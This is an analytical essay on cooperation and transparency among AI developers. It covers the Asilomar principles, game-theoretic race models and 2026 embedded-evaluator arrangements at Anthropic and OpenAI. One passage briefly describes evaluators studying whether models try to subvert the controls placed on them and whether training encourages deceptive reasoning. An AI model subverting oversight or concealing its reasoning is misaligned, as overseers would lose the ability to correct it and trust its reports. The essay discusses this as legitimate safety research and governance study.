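# Cooperation, Trust and Transparency among AI Developers: Does Sharing Reduce Risk?

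## What the norm asks and what can be shared

Cooperation among AI developers is one of the older proposals in AI governance, the field that studies how companies and governments should steer the technology. A developer is a company or laboratory that trains advanced AI models, and a frontier developer works near the current limit of what such models can do. Under the proposal, developers would follow common safety standards and tell each other or the outside world more than businesses usually do, while still competing for customers and researchers. People disagree about whether this would make AI safer, often because they have different kinds of sharing in mind.

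### The two Asilomar principles

The best-known wording of the norm comes from a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working on large-scale risks from technology, held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. More than a hundred people from universities and industry attended, and the meeting produced the institute's 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Two of them concern how developers deal with one another. Principle 4 (Research Culture) calls for "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" among the people who study and build AI. Principle 5 (Race Avoidance) is more specific: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

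Race Avoidance and Research Culture overlap less than they seem to. Race Avoidance concerns safety standards, and a company could satisfy it without publishing anything. Research Culture isn't limited to any subject. Read literally, it covers both a method for stopping a chatbot from helping to build a bomb and the recipe for a more capable chatbot.

*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) describes how the Asilomar principles were drafted. The organisers condensed the views in reports on the risks and opportunities of AI into a list, and surveyed the attendees before the meeting. At Asilomar, small groups revised the list, sometimes leaving several competing versions of a principle, and a final survey measured support for each version. Every principle on the final list had the support of at least 90% of the participants, and 5,720 people have signed since.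 This is wide agreement, but a 90% threshold probably favours wording that leaves the hard choices open.

For *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*, an article for the institute, Conn (2017) interviewed researchers and ethicists about the Research Culture principle. All of them agreed with it, and their doubts were mostly about how to carry it out. Susan Craw of Robert Gordon University thought it might work better in universities than in companies, which depend on competitive advantage. Susan Schneider, a philosopher, warned that some organisations, including governments, might not follow it. John Havens, who directed an ethics initiative at the engineers' association IEEE, asked what a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency is, and wanted a concrete next step. Patrick Lin of California Polytechnic State University doubted that there was a single AI community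 to have a culture, because he saw a mix of programmers, roboticists and data scientists. Conn pointed out that the principle does not distinguish collaboration on safety from collaboration on development.

The case in favour was partly about timing. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, told Conn that the aim was to settle norms and expectations before anyone had a strong incentive to act otherwise. Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, added that AI research already had good habits, especially open publication, and that researchers were scarce enough to hold their employers to those habits. Both arguments depended on the conditions of 2017, and Greene's applies only until someone has a strong incentive to act otherwise.

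### Cooperation, trust and transparency

Havens's question needs an answer before anyone can test the norm, because its three nouns stand for different things.

Rivals cooperate when they act on a shared standard or task because each expects the others to do the same. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, count a company as cooperating if it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, and as defecting if it lets that investment drop. They add that in practice cooperation comes in degrees, and that a company can defect without meaning to, by failing to foresee the effects of spending too little on safety. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), says that developers cooperate "not by ceasing to compete but by taking appropriate safety precautions".

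A developer's trust in a rival is the probability it assigns to that rival keeping to the shared standard. This probability can differ from one rival to the next.

Transparency means making information about one's models, methods, plans or failures available to a specific audience. The definition includes the audience because a company can be transparent to one group and not to others, for example by showing its test results only to a government institute.

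Cooperation, transparency and trust can each occur without the others. Firms can cooperate out of public view. After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry set up its own inspectorate, which evaluates plants and, as OpenAI notes, shares the results within the industry. Firms can also publish without cooperating. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom observed that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. He found that companies have a self-interested reason to allow this, because talented researchers want to build a reputation and are easier to hire if they can publish. Publishing does not commit a company to any standard of care. A developer can also trust another without checking. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious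 project that came close to human-level general AI first. A rival that relied on this promise would have had little evidence for it beyond the text.

Much of the argument for the norm rests on a link between transparency and cooperation. Askell and colleagues reason that information about a company's intentions and conduct can make others think it more likely to cooperate, which makes them more likely to cooperate in turn. This works only when the information is reassuring. A developer that clearly sees a rival skipping its safety tests will trust that rival less and, by the same reasoning, will be more tempted to skip its own.

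### What is shared, and with whom

"Transparency" is still too broad a term to evaluate. Bostrom describes openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) similarly divides information into technical (papers, data, source code) and strategic (goals, forecasts, the membership of ethics boards), and argues for judging each separately. A developer can share five broad kinds of information: its progress and capabilities, its safety methods, its research with the code and weights, its knowledge of incidents and threats, and its goals and plans. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training. A model has "open weights" when its developer publishes them, which lets anyone with enough computing power run and modify the model. Four audiences can receive each kind of information, roughly as follows.

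| | Rivals, in confidence | Auditors | Government | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Progress and capabilities** | Word of how far a model in training has got | Access to a model before its release | Notice of an unusually capable model | Benchmark scores at launch |
| **Safety methods** | A filter for dangerous requests, with its code | Inspection of how the safeguards work | A filed description of the safeguards | A paper on the technique |
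| **Research, code and weights** | A joint research project | Code read on the company's premises | Weights lent to a state testing body | Open weights |
| **Incidents and threats** | Warning of an attack under way | Logs of a failure | An incident report | A published account of what went wrong |
| **Goals and plans** | A pledge to assist a rival near the finish | Records of how the board decides | A schedule of planned training runs | A charter |

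Bostrom assessed nearly every row separately. He called openness about safety techniques unambiguously good, provided it does not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. He generally welcomed openness about goals and governance because it favours projects whose aims many people can accept. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects, since it gives society time to prepare but worsens the race in some models. Over the long run, he worried most about openness about science and source code. His scheme has no separate category for incidents, and they fit badly into the existing ones because an account of how a system failed can help people repair it or attack it, depending on who reads it.

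Bostrom's condition about spillover matters a good deal because sharing one kind of information often reveals another. A detailed paper on controlling a model will often reveal what the model can do and something about how it was built. Krakovna hoped to make finer distinctions within the technical category, for instance by publishing the code that specifies what a system is optimising for while withholding the code that does the optimising. She also thought papers were less dangerous than code, because results are hard to reproduce from a paper alone. How cleanly a developer can separate one kind of information from another is an empirical question, and the answer varies from case to case.

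The effects of sharing depend as much on who receives the information as on what it contains. A developer that finds a way around safeguards common to several companies' models can warn those companies privately and give them time to fix the problem, whereas a public warning would reach attackers at the same time. The choice of audience is also a political question. Some people, as Bostrom put it, would aim disclosures at experts because they fear that a wide debate would produce more heat than light, while others think the stakes are too high to leave to programmers, executives and officials. Openness about capabilities also shows a government when and where it would have to intervene to take control of a project, which some readers will see as a benefit and others as a danger.

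### The race

Most arguments for cooperation start from the fear of a race in which being first is rewarded and taking care slows a developer down. Askell and colleagues describe several companies building a similar system, each of which values first place above second and second above third. One company moves money and staff from safety testing to development. This improves its expected place and worsens the others', which gives them a reason to make the same cut. Once all have done so, their relative positions are roughly unchanged, but every company is building a riskier system than it would have liked. Greene, also interviewed in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), made the moral version of the argument, that whoever cuts corners raises the chance of a private benefit by raising the chance of a shared harm.

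All this depends on the safety–performance trade-off, the assumption that effort spent on safety lowers a developer's chance of being first. Bostrom describes two ways this could happen. Safety work could take extra time. If a control mechanism needs six months of work after the rest of the system is finished, any team that does the work gives up its lead to one that doesn't. Safety could also reduce performance, for example if the safe version of a system ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Askell and colleagues need only the weaker claim that money spent on safety would have sped up development more if spent elsewhere. Safety work may well speed up development somewhat under this assumption.

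The assumption isn't always true. Havens told Conn that a company that cuts corners on safety is less likely to offer a better product. He is surely right about some safety measures, since customers pay for a model that does what they ask. Developers don't need a norm to make them invest in measures that help sell the product, so the norm matters for those that mostly benefit people who aren't customers.

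Being first may also be less of an advantage than racing developers think. Askell and colleagues concede that followers can free-ride on the leader's research and enter a market they understand better, and they present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic cases. They also doubt that the race has an end, since developers may have to keep competing to stay ahead. Drug companies also profit from speed but don't race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the minimum level of safety.

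By the end of 2026 the field was crowded, and the period Greene describes, before the strong incentives arrive, was over. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) reports that in early November Google's best model scored 60 points on a widely used index, Anthropic's scored 59, and an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 46. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (Amar Ujala, 2026) counts twelve major models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 over the year.

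### The case for openness and the case against

People who favour openness expect it to expose errors, and Bostrom, who is not an advocate of it, gives a good reason why it would. A team gets constant objective feedback on whether its system is capable but much less on whether it is safe, so it can more easily fool itself about safety, and outsiders can correct this. Outsiders may also care more about safety relative to performance, since they don't profit from the product. Openness should also reduce suspicion between developers. A developer that expects to share in the gains even if a rival wins has less reason to hurry, and rivals can more easily trust that the gains will be shared if they can see each other's goals and commitments.

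Arthur Kantrowitz made an older argument for openness, based on national security, in a 1989 essay that *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* discusses. He held that societies that keep secrets in a technological contest lose more than they gain in the long run, so open societies end up with better technology than their adversaries. His conclusion doesn't fully apply to AI development because it is about how to win such a contest. Someone who fears the race itself could accept his whole argument and still worry.

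The case against openness is that it helps every developer who is behind, including those who shouldn't catch up. Bostrom argues that if all developers have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so the gaps between them shrink. The leader then cannot pause for those six months of control work. A larger pool of competitors is also more likely to include a team willing to go ahead without safeguards. Misuse is a separate worry that doesn't depend on a race. Someone who has a model's weights can train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy or make every user install a fix.

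The two cases are largely about different rows of the table. Hardly anyone objects to publishing a method that only makes models safer, and the conflict is over capabilities, code and weights. For these, Bostrom offered a compromise in which a developer starts open and closes later, since whatever it releases while dangerous systems are still far off will have spread anyway by the time they arrive. He acknowledged that a policy the developer can reverse is worthless as a promise to share. The compromise also requires that someone recognise when to close and that the leader still have a lead to protect at that point. A gap of one point on an index suggests that little lead may remain, at least among the companies at the very top. Their lead over the best open-weight model is a good deal wider, and publishing a frontier model's weights would close it.

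## Trust between rivals and when cooperation holds

Companies that are nearly tied for the lead have good reason to watch each other for cuts in safety work. Askell and colleagues tried to work out when such companies would still keep to a common standard. Their answer depends partly on how much the companies trust each other and partly on what each stands to win or lose, because those stakes determine how much trust is enough.

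### Why companies that want to be careful might not be

A company that wants a safe AI system has to test it, study its likely effects and sometimes do new research to make it reliable. The company may never recover this expense through higher sales or fewer lawsuits. Being careful can also mean giving up a product altogether, as when a company declines to build a kind of facial recognition because it would undermine civil liberties.

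In most industries, customers, courts and regulators penalize companies for carelessness. Askell and colleagues think this pressure is weaker in AI. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and the company may not know either, because neural networks are hard to interpret. Many of the people likely to be harmed aren't customers. For example, a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial is more likely to harm the defendants than its buyer. Once the damages from a disaster exceed what a company and its insurer could pay, the threat of a lawsuit gives the company no extra reason to prevent a larger one. Regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can generally move to another.

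If there is also a reward for coming first, each company has a reason to cut its safety work whenever it expects the others to cut theirs. This is a collective action problem for the companies only if they themselves dislike the result, so that all of them would be better off cooperating even though each expects to do better by not cooperating. If they were content with the risk and only outsiders suffered, they would have no reason to organise against it, and someone else would have to stop them. A price war also traps companies in something they would rather avoid, but customers gain from it, and antitrust law exists partly to keep such competition going. A race to the bottom on safety is different if it leaves systems riskier than both the public and the companies want.

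Askell and colleagues concede that some of this may be false. They doubt the advantage of being first partly because business researchers have argued that latecomers often do better than pioneers. A company that loses little by being slow has little reason to skimp on safety. Even in a race that never ends, a company with a large lead is less tempted to trade safety for speed.

They also concede that companies have their own reasons to be safe, since the people who run, fund and work for them care about what their products do. The paper treats companies as pure profit-seekers in order to study a bad case, although its authors don't find this plausible and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. But a company can care sincerely about safety and still cut its testing because it believes a less careful rival will win otherwise. In the extreme case the paper mentions, the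 winner releases a system it thinks is worse than no system at all, because it expects the rival's to be even worse.

### How much trust is enough

A small example shows how trust and incentives interact. Two developers each choose between care and haste without seeing the other's choice. The numbers are invented, and each is the payoff to the developer whose choice is on the left.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
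|---|---|---|
| **Care** | 4 | 0 |
| **Haste** | 3 | 2 |

If both developers are careful, each gets a payoff of 4, the best outcome for both. If only one hurries, it finishes first with a riskier product and gets 3, while the careful one gets nothing. If both hurry, neither gains a lead and each gets 2.

Let *p* be the probability that a developer assigns to its rival being careful. The expected payoff is 4*p* from being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2 from hurrying. Being careful is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, which means *p* must be at least 2/3. A developer that sees a 60% chance of its rival being careful therefore still does better on average by hurrying.

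In this game, each developer is careful if it expects the other to be careful and hurries if it expects the other to hurry, so either expectation proves correct when both share it. One pair of developers could be careful and another hasty, even with identical values and products, only because they believe different things about each other. The Asilomar principle's emphasis on trust makes good sense for a game like this.

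Suppose that haste against a careful rival yields 5 rather than 3. Care still yields 4*p*, but haste yields 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, which is larger for every possible *p*. Even a developer certain that its rival will be careful does better by rushing, so no amount of trust is enough. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Whether more trust would make AI development safer therefore depends on whether the reward for beating a careful rival is closer to 3 or to 5, and nobody has measured it.

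The general rule is short. Write *a* for the payoff when both are careful, *b* for being careful while the rival is hasty, *c* for being hasty while the rival is careful and *d* for both being hasty. If *a* is larger than *c* and *d* is larger than *b*, care is the better choice once

*p* ≥ (*d* − *b*) / [(*d* − *b*) + (*a* − *c*)].

A developer loses *d* − *b* if it is the only careful one, and *a* − *c* if it cheats a careful rival.

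### The five factors

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is high trust, meaning a high *p*. The other four each change a payoff, and a one-point change from any of them in the first table lowers the trust needed from 2/3 to 1/2.

| Factor | Change in the example | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside: mutual care is worth more | 4 becomes 5 | 1/2 |
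| Low exposure: the betrayed party loses less | 0 becomes 1 | 1/2 |
| Low advantage: cheating a careful rival gains less | 3 becomes 2 | 1/2 |
| Shared downside: mutual haste is worse for both | 2 becomes 1 | 1/2 |

OpenAI gives everyday examples in its summary of the paper. Exposure was low when the European Union required lead-free solder in electronics, because a manufacturer that kept using lead couldn't sell there and so didn't harm the others. Advantage is low for makers of USB connectors, because a nonstandard connector doesn't fit most devices. The example of shared upside is meetings where fraud and risk staff from different companies compare what they have learned.

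When the changes are larger, the factors differ in how much they reduce the trust needed. If a betrayed developer gets 2, as much as it would have got by hurrying too, it risks nothing by being careful and needs no trust. Each further increase in the value of mutual care helps less. The threshold is 2/5 at a value of 6 and 2/9 at 10, and it never reaches zero. So in the first table, protecting the careful developer is the surest remedy. In the prisoner's dilemma, this protection isn't enough by itself, because cheating a careful rival still yields 5, against 4 for mutual care. Trust can help there only if the reward for cheating falls or the value of mutual care rises.

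A close race makes cooperation harder. According to Askell and colleagues, a near-equal rival makes cheating more valuable, which makes each developer doubt the other more. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of the race. Trust and incentives also reinforce each other. A developer that sees its rival gain less from haste has reason to trust it more, and when one side visibly becomes more trusting, the other has reason to do the same. Distrust spreads in the same way, so it can help to forgive an occasional breach that may have been a mistake or a misunderstanding.

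In some games, more trust makes care less likely, an exception the paper covers only in a few footnotes. Suppose that, in the table where cheating yields 5, mutual haste is a catastrophe worth −1 to each developer. Care then has an expected payoff of 4*p* and haste 6*p* − 1, so a developer should be careful only if it thinks the probability that its rival is careful, *p*, is below 1/2. If it is confident that its rival will hold back, it can hurry without much fear of the catastrophe. Some people see AI development in a similar way, believing that one reckless project is survivable but several are not. In that case, a developer that convinces its rivals of its own caution may encourage them to hurry.

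Modelling the problem as a single choice also makes it look harder than it is, because real developers choose repeatedly and can punish a breach. Suppose that two developers in the prisoner's dilemma agree to be careful until one of them cheats and to be hasty forever after. A developer that cheats gets 5 instead of 4 once, then 2 instead of 4 in every later round. Each developer does at least as well by keeping the agreement if the next round matters at least a third as much as the present one. This works only if the other developer would notice a breach, so information about conduct is valuable even where a reputation for good intentions would be useless. It also requires a next round, and Askell and colleagues point out that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once.

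They also acknowledge that in reality, unlike in their game, a developer may not be able to tell whether its rival has broken a vague agreement.

### Changing the game

One of the four strategies the paper recommends is to correct false beliefs. Two developers may think they are in a prisoner's dilemma when they are in the game in the first table, perhaps because they count only gains relative to each other, or because one of them underestimates the danger and the other knows it. Public statements help a little. The long list of signatures on the Asilomar principles, for example, lets each signatory see that the others claim the same concern.

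Companies can also do joint research on problems whose solutions everyone can use, such as ways of proving what a system can do, datasets for safety work and defences against faked video and audio. Joint work makes it easier for companies to be careful and lets each see what the others are working on. But it is difficult to arrange because research code is often hard to separate from a company's products.

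The strategy closest to the norm of transparency is to open more of development to oversight, for example by publishing how the company makes decisions, admitting visitors or letting outsiders examine a system in detail. Askell and colleagues don't want full transparency, which they consider neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. They suggest that rivals take turns opening up a little more, so that neither can gain much by cheating at any one step. Finally, companies and outsiders can reward care and punish carelessness through praise and criticism, money, law or early access to the newest computing hardware.

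Sharing the winnings is a more direct way to change the payoffs, and Askell and colleagues mention it in a note. O'Keefe and colleagues developed the idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). Under such a clause, a company promises, before anyone knows who will win, to give away part of its profits if they ever reach a substantial share of the world's economic output. The promise costs little while a windfall is improbable. Because everyone would share in the gains whoever won, the clause increases shared upside and reduces exposure and advantage.

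The example shows that the clause's design matters. Taking the same percentage of every payoff doesn't change the comparison between care and haste. If the clause takes only from the largest profits, removing 2 from the 5 that a successful cheat earns, the payoffs return to those in the first table, and trust of 2/3 is enough again. If those 2 points also go to the careful rival, care is at least as good as haste at every level of trust. The windfall clause would send the money to the public, so its effect probably lies between these cases, depending on how much a losing company values benefits that it shares with everyone else. The clause also has to bind the winner when it is richest and most powerful.

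### What happens when people play

Role-play offers some evidence on whether people behave like the players in these tables. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game that they and others ran over four years. Participants play governments and AI companies, decide what to develop and how to deal with each other, and then face the results that facilitators announce. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world, and cooperation between states was important in avoiding catastrophe. Players reached international agreements, but these often came under strain. Unexpected crises and security against theft also mattered a great deal.

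I would not rest much on these findings alone.

The evidence comes from the facilitators' experience across many sessions, not a controlled comparison, and facilitators who decide the consequences of each move can build their own expectations into the result. The players also have nothing at stake, unlike executives, who risk their companies. Still, the games offer a plausible account of how agreements fail, in which players can reach a deal but are unable to rely on it.

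### Earning trust

Any developer can say that it takes safety seriously, whether or not it does. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) therefore urged developers to make claims that outsiders can check against evidence. It recommended several ways to produce such evidence, including outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, records of the steps in building a system and precise measurement of the computing power that a project uses. If outsiders can see the records, they can check a claim about how much computing power a developer used for particular tests before release much more easily than a claim that it tests its models thoroughly.

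An outside auditor is useful between rivals because it can examine what a competitor must not see and report only the conclusion. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished or nearly finished models. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access close to an employee's, and can follow how the company trains a model and responds to warnings.

In a September 2026 essay calling for slower development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would admit such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. This looks like the gradual opening that Askell and colleagues had recommended, with one company moving first and its rival following. The two companies' actions since then have been less alike.

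On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the details. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

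OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They get more access than outsiders usually do: ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls people place on them. Their questions include whether training encourages such behaviour and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

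This is still less than Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six weeks of access, from early December, are not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors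 can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors. He thinks it plausibly satisfies the looser pledge on outside evaluators that AI companies signed at the White House in September, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That verdict seems fair, and rivals such as Anthropic should probably trust OpenAI's next promise somewhat less as a result. But they know about the shortfall only because the assessors published their terms, and that openness also has some value.

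Access to staff matters because employees know where the problems are. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. If former colleagues are now afraid to speak, as Balesni says, assessors will learn less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

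### Inspection and secrecy

Some of these restrictions may be excuses, but there is a real difficulty behind them, familiar from arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons because inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that the other side gains a military advantage. Sometimes no level of inspection does both. They find this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in great-power rivalry between the world wars and in the Cold War.

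AI developers face a commercial version of it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded staff would carry secrets to competitors, and that early in October both were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. One source described possible safeguards, such as having company employees watch the evaluators at work. That would protect secrets but make candid interviews difficult.

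The clearest case so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would give others a roadmap and worsen the risks METR worries about. He added that this assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised.

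McCandlish's argument is convenient for Anthropic, which also called the material commercially sensitive, but that doesn't make it wrong. In a study of what makes research faster, the evidence is nearly the same as instructions for doing it. Other questions should be easier to answer without giving away methods. An assessor could confirm that a company ran its planned safety tests, and didn't shorten them to meet a release date, while revealing little about how to build the model. A rival deciding whether to be careful or to rush mainly needs to know this. Questions about whether training itself encourages deceptive behaviour, which Apollo is studying, probably fall in between, because the evidence includes the details of the training.

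When the evidence stays secret, a rival has to take the assessor's word. Its trust in the developer then depends on its trust in the assessor, and the assessor's independence becomes the weak point. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves individual team members and can choose which employees they meet. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and its complete findings will go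 to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is a useful check on OpenAI's managers, but competitors won't see the complete findings.

Even an independent assessor with full access may not be able to give a rival the assurance it wants. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI systems, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from safety tests beyond the settings in which evaluators run them. An assessor can therefore report what a company did more reliably than it can predict what a model will do. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle hold the two to the same standard. One safeguard under discussion would stop evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. If that rule covered whole organisations as well as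 individuals, no assessor could compare the two companies from the inside.

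## Whether developers should know how far along their rivals are

An evaluator who works inside a developer learns how careful that developer is and how good its unreleased models are. Rivals would like to know both. Evidence of care should reassure them, but learning how capable the developer's next model is could lead them either to slow down or to speed up. A developer that finds it is far ahead can slow down without losing its lead, but one that finds it is level with a rival may think it has to hurry.

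Analyses of AI races differ on whether not knowing rivals' progress makes a race more dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on competition between states, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long period before artificial general intelligence arrives, when nobody is sure how advanced the technology is and miscalculation is more likely. The best-known mathematical model of an AI race supports nearly the opposite conclusion.

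### A race under three states of knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ* with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

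A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, and minds a rival's success as much as a disaster when *e* = 1.

The number *µ* determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Skipping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, this seldom changes who wins, but if they range from 0 to 0.5, any team can overtake any other by skipping enough precautions.

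Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team would gain by changing only its own choices.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams are in the same position and choose the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it, and losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/*µ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, so its expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If this value is more than 1, every team chooses total safety.

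In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. The same balancing gives a team of capability *x* a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams cut safety the most because they seldom win, so a small rise in score increases their chances by a large proportion.

When information is public, every team knows the others' capabilities, and only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth less than *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Trying to win is therefore not worthwhile if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or total safety if the gap is at least *e*. A leader with a small lead must choose very little safety to stay ahead.

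Three match-ups between two teams show how much the results can vary. All three use *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1.5, and the percentages are the risk that the winner causes a disaster.

| Capabilities of the two teams | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.1 | 25% | 40% | 90% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 25% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 25% | 85% | 90% |

Two strong, evenly matched teams are far more dangerous if they know how far along each other is. A strong team with a weak rival is perfectly safe if it knows the rival's progress, but takes a needless 40% risk if it doesn't. Whether this knowledge reduces risk overall depends on how often each kind of match-up occurs.

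### Two cases with different answers

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the total risk of disaster. The formulas change once *µ* is large enough for some teams to choose total safety.

| What each team knows | Risk when µ is low | Risk when µ is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Only its own | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], if µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
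| Everyone's | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)], if µ < e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

For two teams with the settings of the match-ups, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1.5, the risk with no information is 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. With private information it is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. With public information, the longer formula applies because *µ* is above *e*, and the risk is 1 − 0.5 + 0.125/6.75, or about 52%. Each addition to what the teams know raises the risk, as the paper's abstract claims.

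Now let enmity (*e*) and *µ* both be 0.5. With no information the risk is 1 − 0.5/1, or 50%. With private information it is 1 − 1/4.5, about 78%, and with public information it is 1 − 0.5/1.5, about 67%. Moving from private to public information therefore lowers the risk by 11 percentage points, so the abstract's general statement that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities is too strong. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that public information can be safer than private when *µ* and enmity are both low. The formulas give a broader rule, that public information is safer than private for any number of teams whenever *µ* is below *e* and *e* is below 1.

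Public information compares worse with private information as *µ* grows because its risk falls more slowly. With private information, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. The chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/*µ*ⁿ. With public information, the danger comes from a near tie at the top, which becomes less likely only in proportion to 1/*µ*. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the two risks are equal, at about 27%, when *µ* is about 1.67.

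In the model, complete ignorance is always safest. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because researchers knew their resources but had no idea how hard AI would be. A company that trains and tests frontier models is no longer that ignorant about its own models. It has to choose between private and public information, and the model gives no general answer about which is safer.

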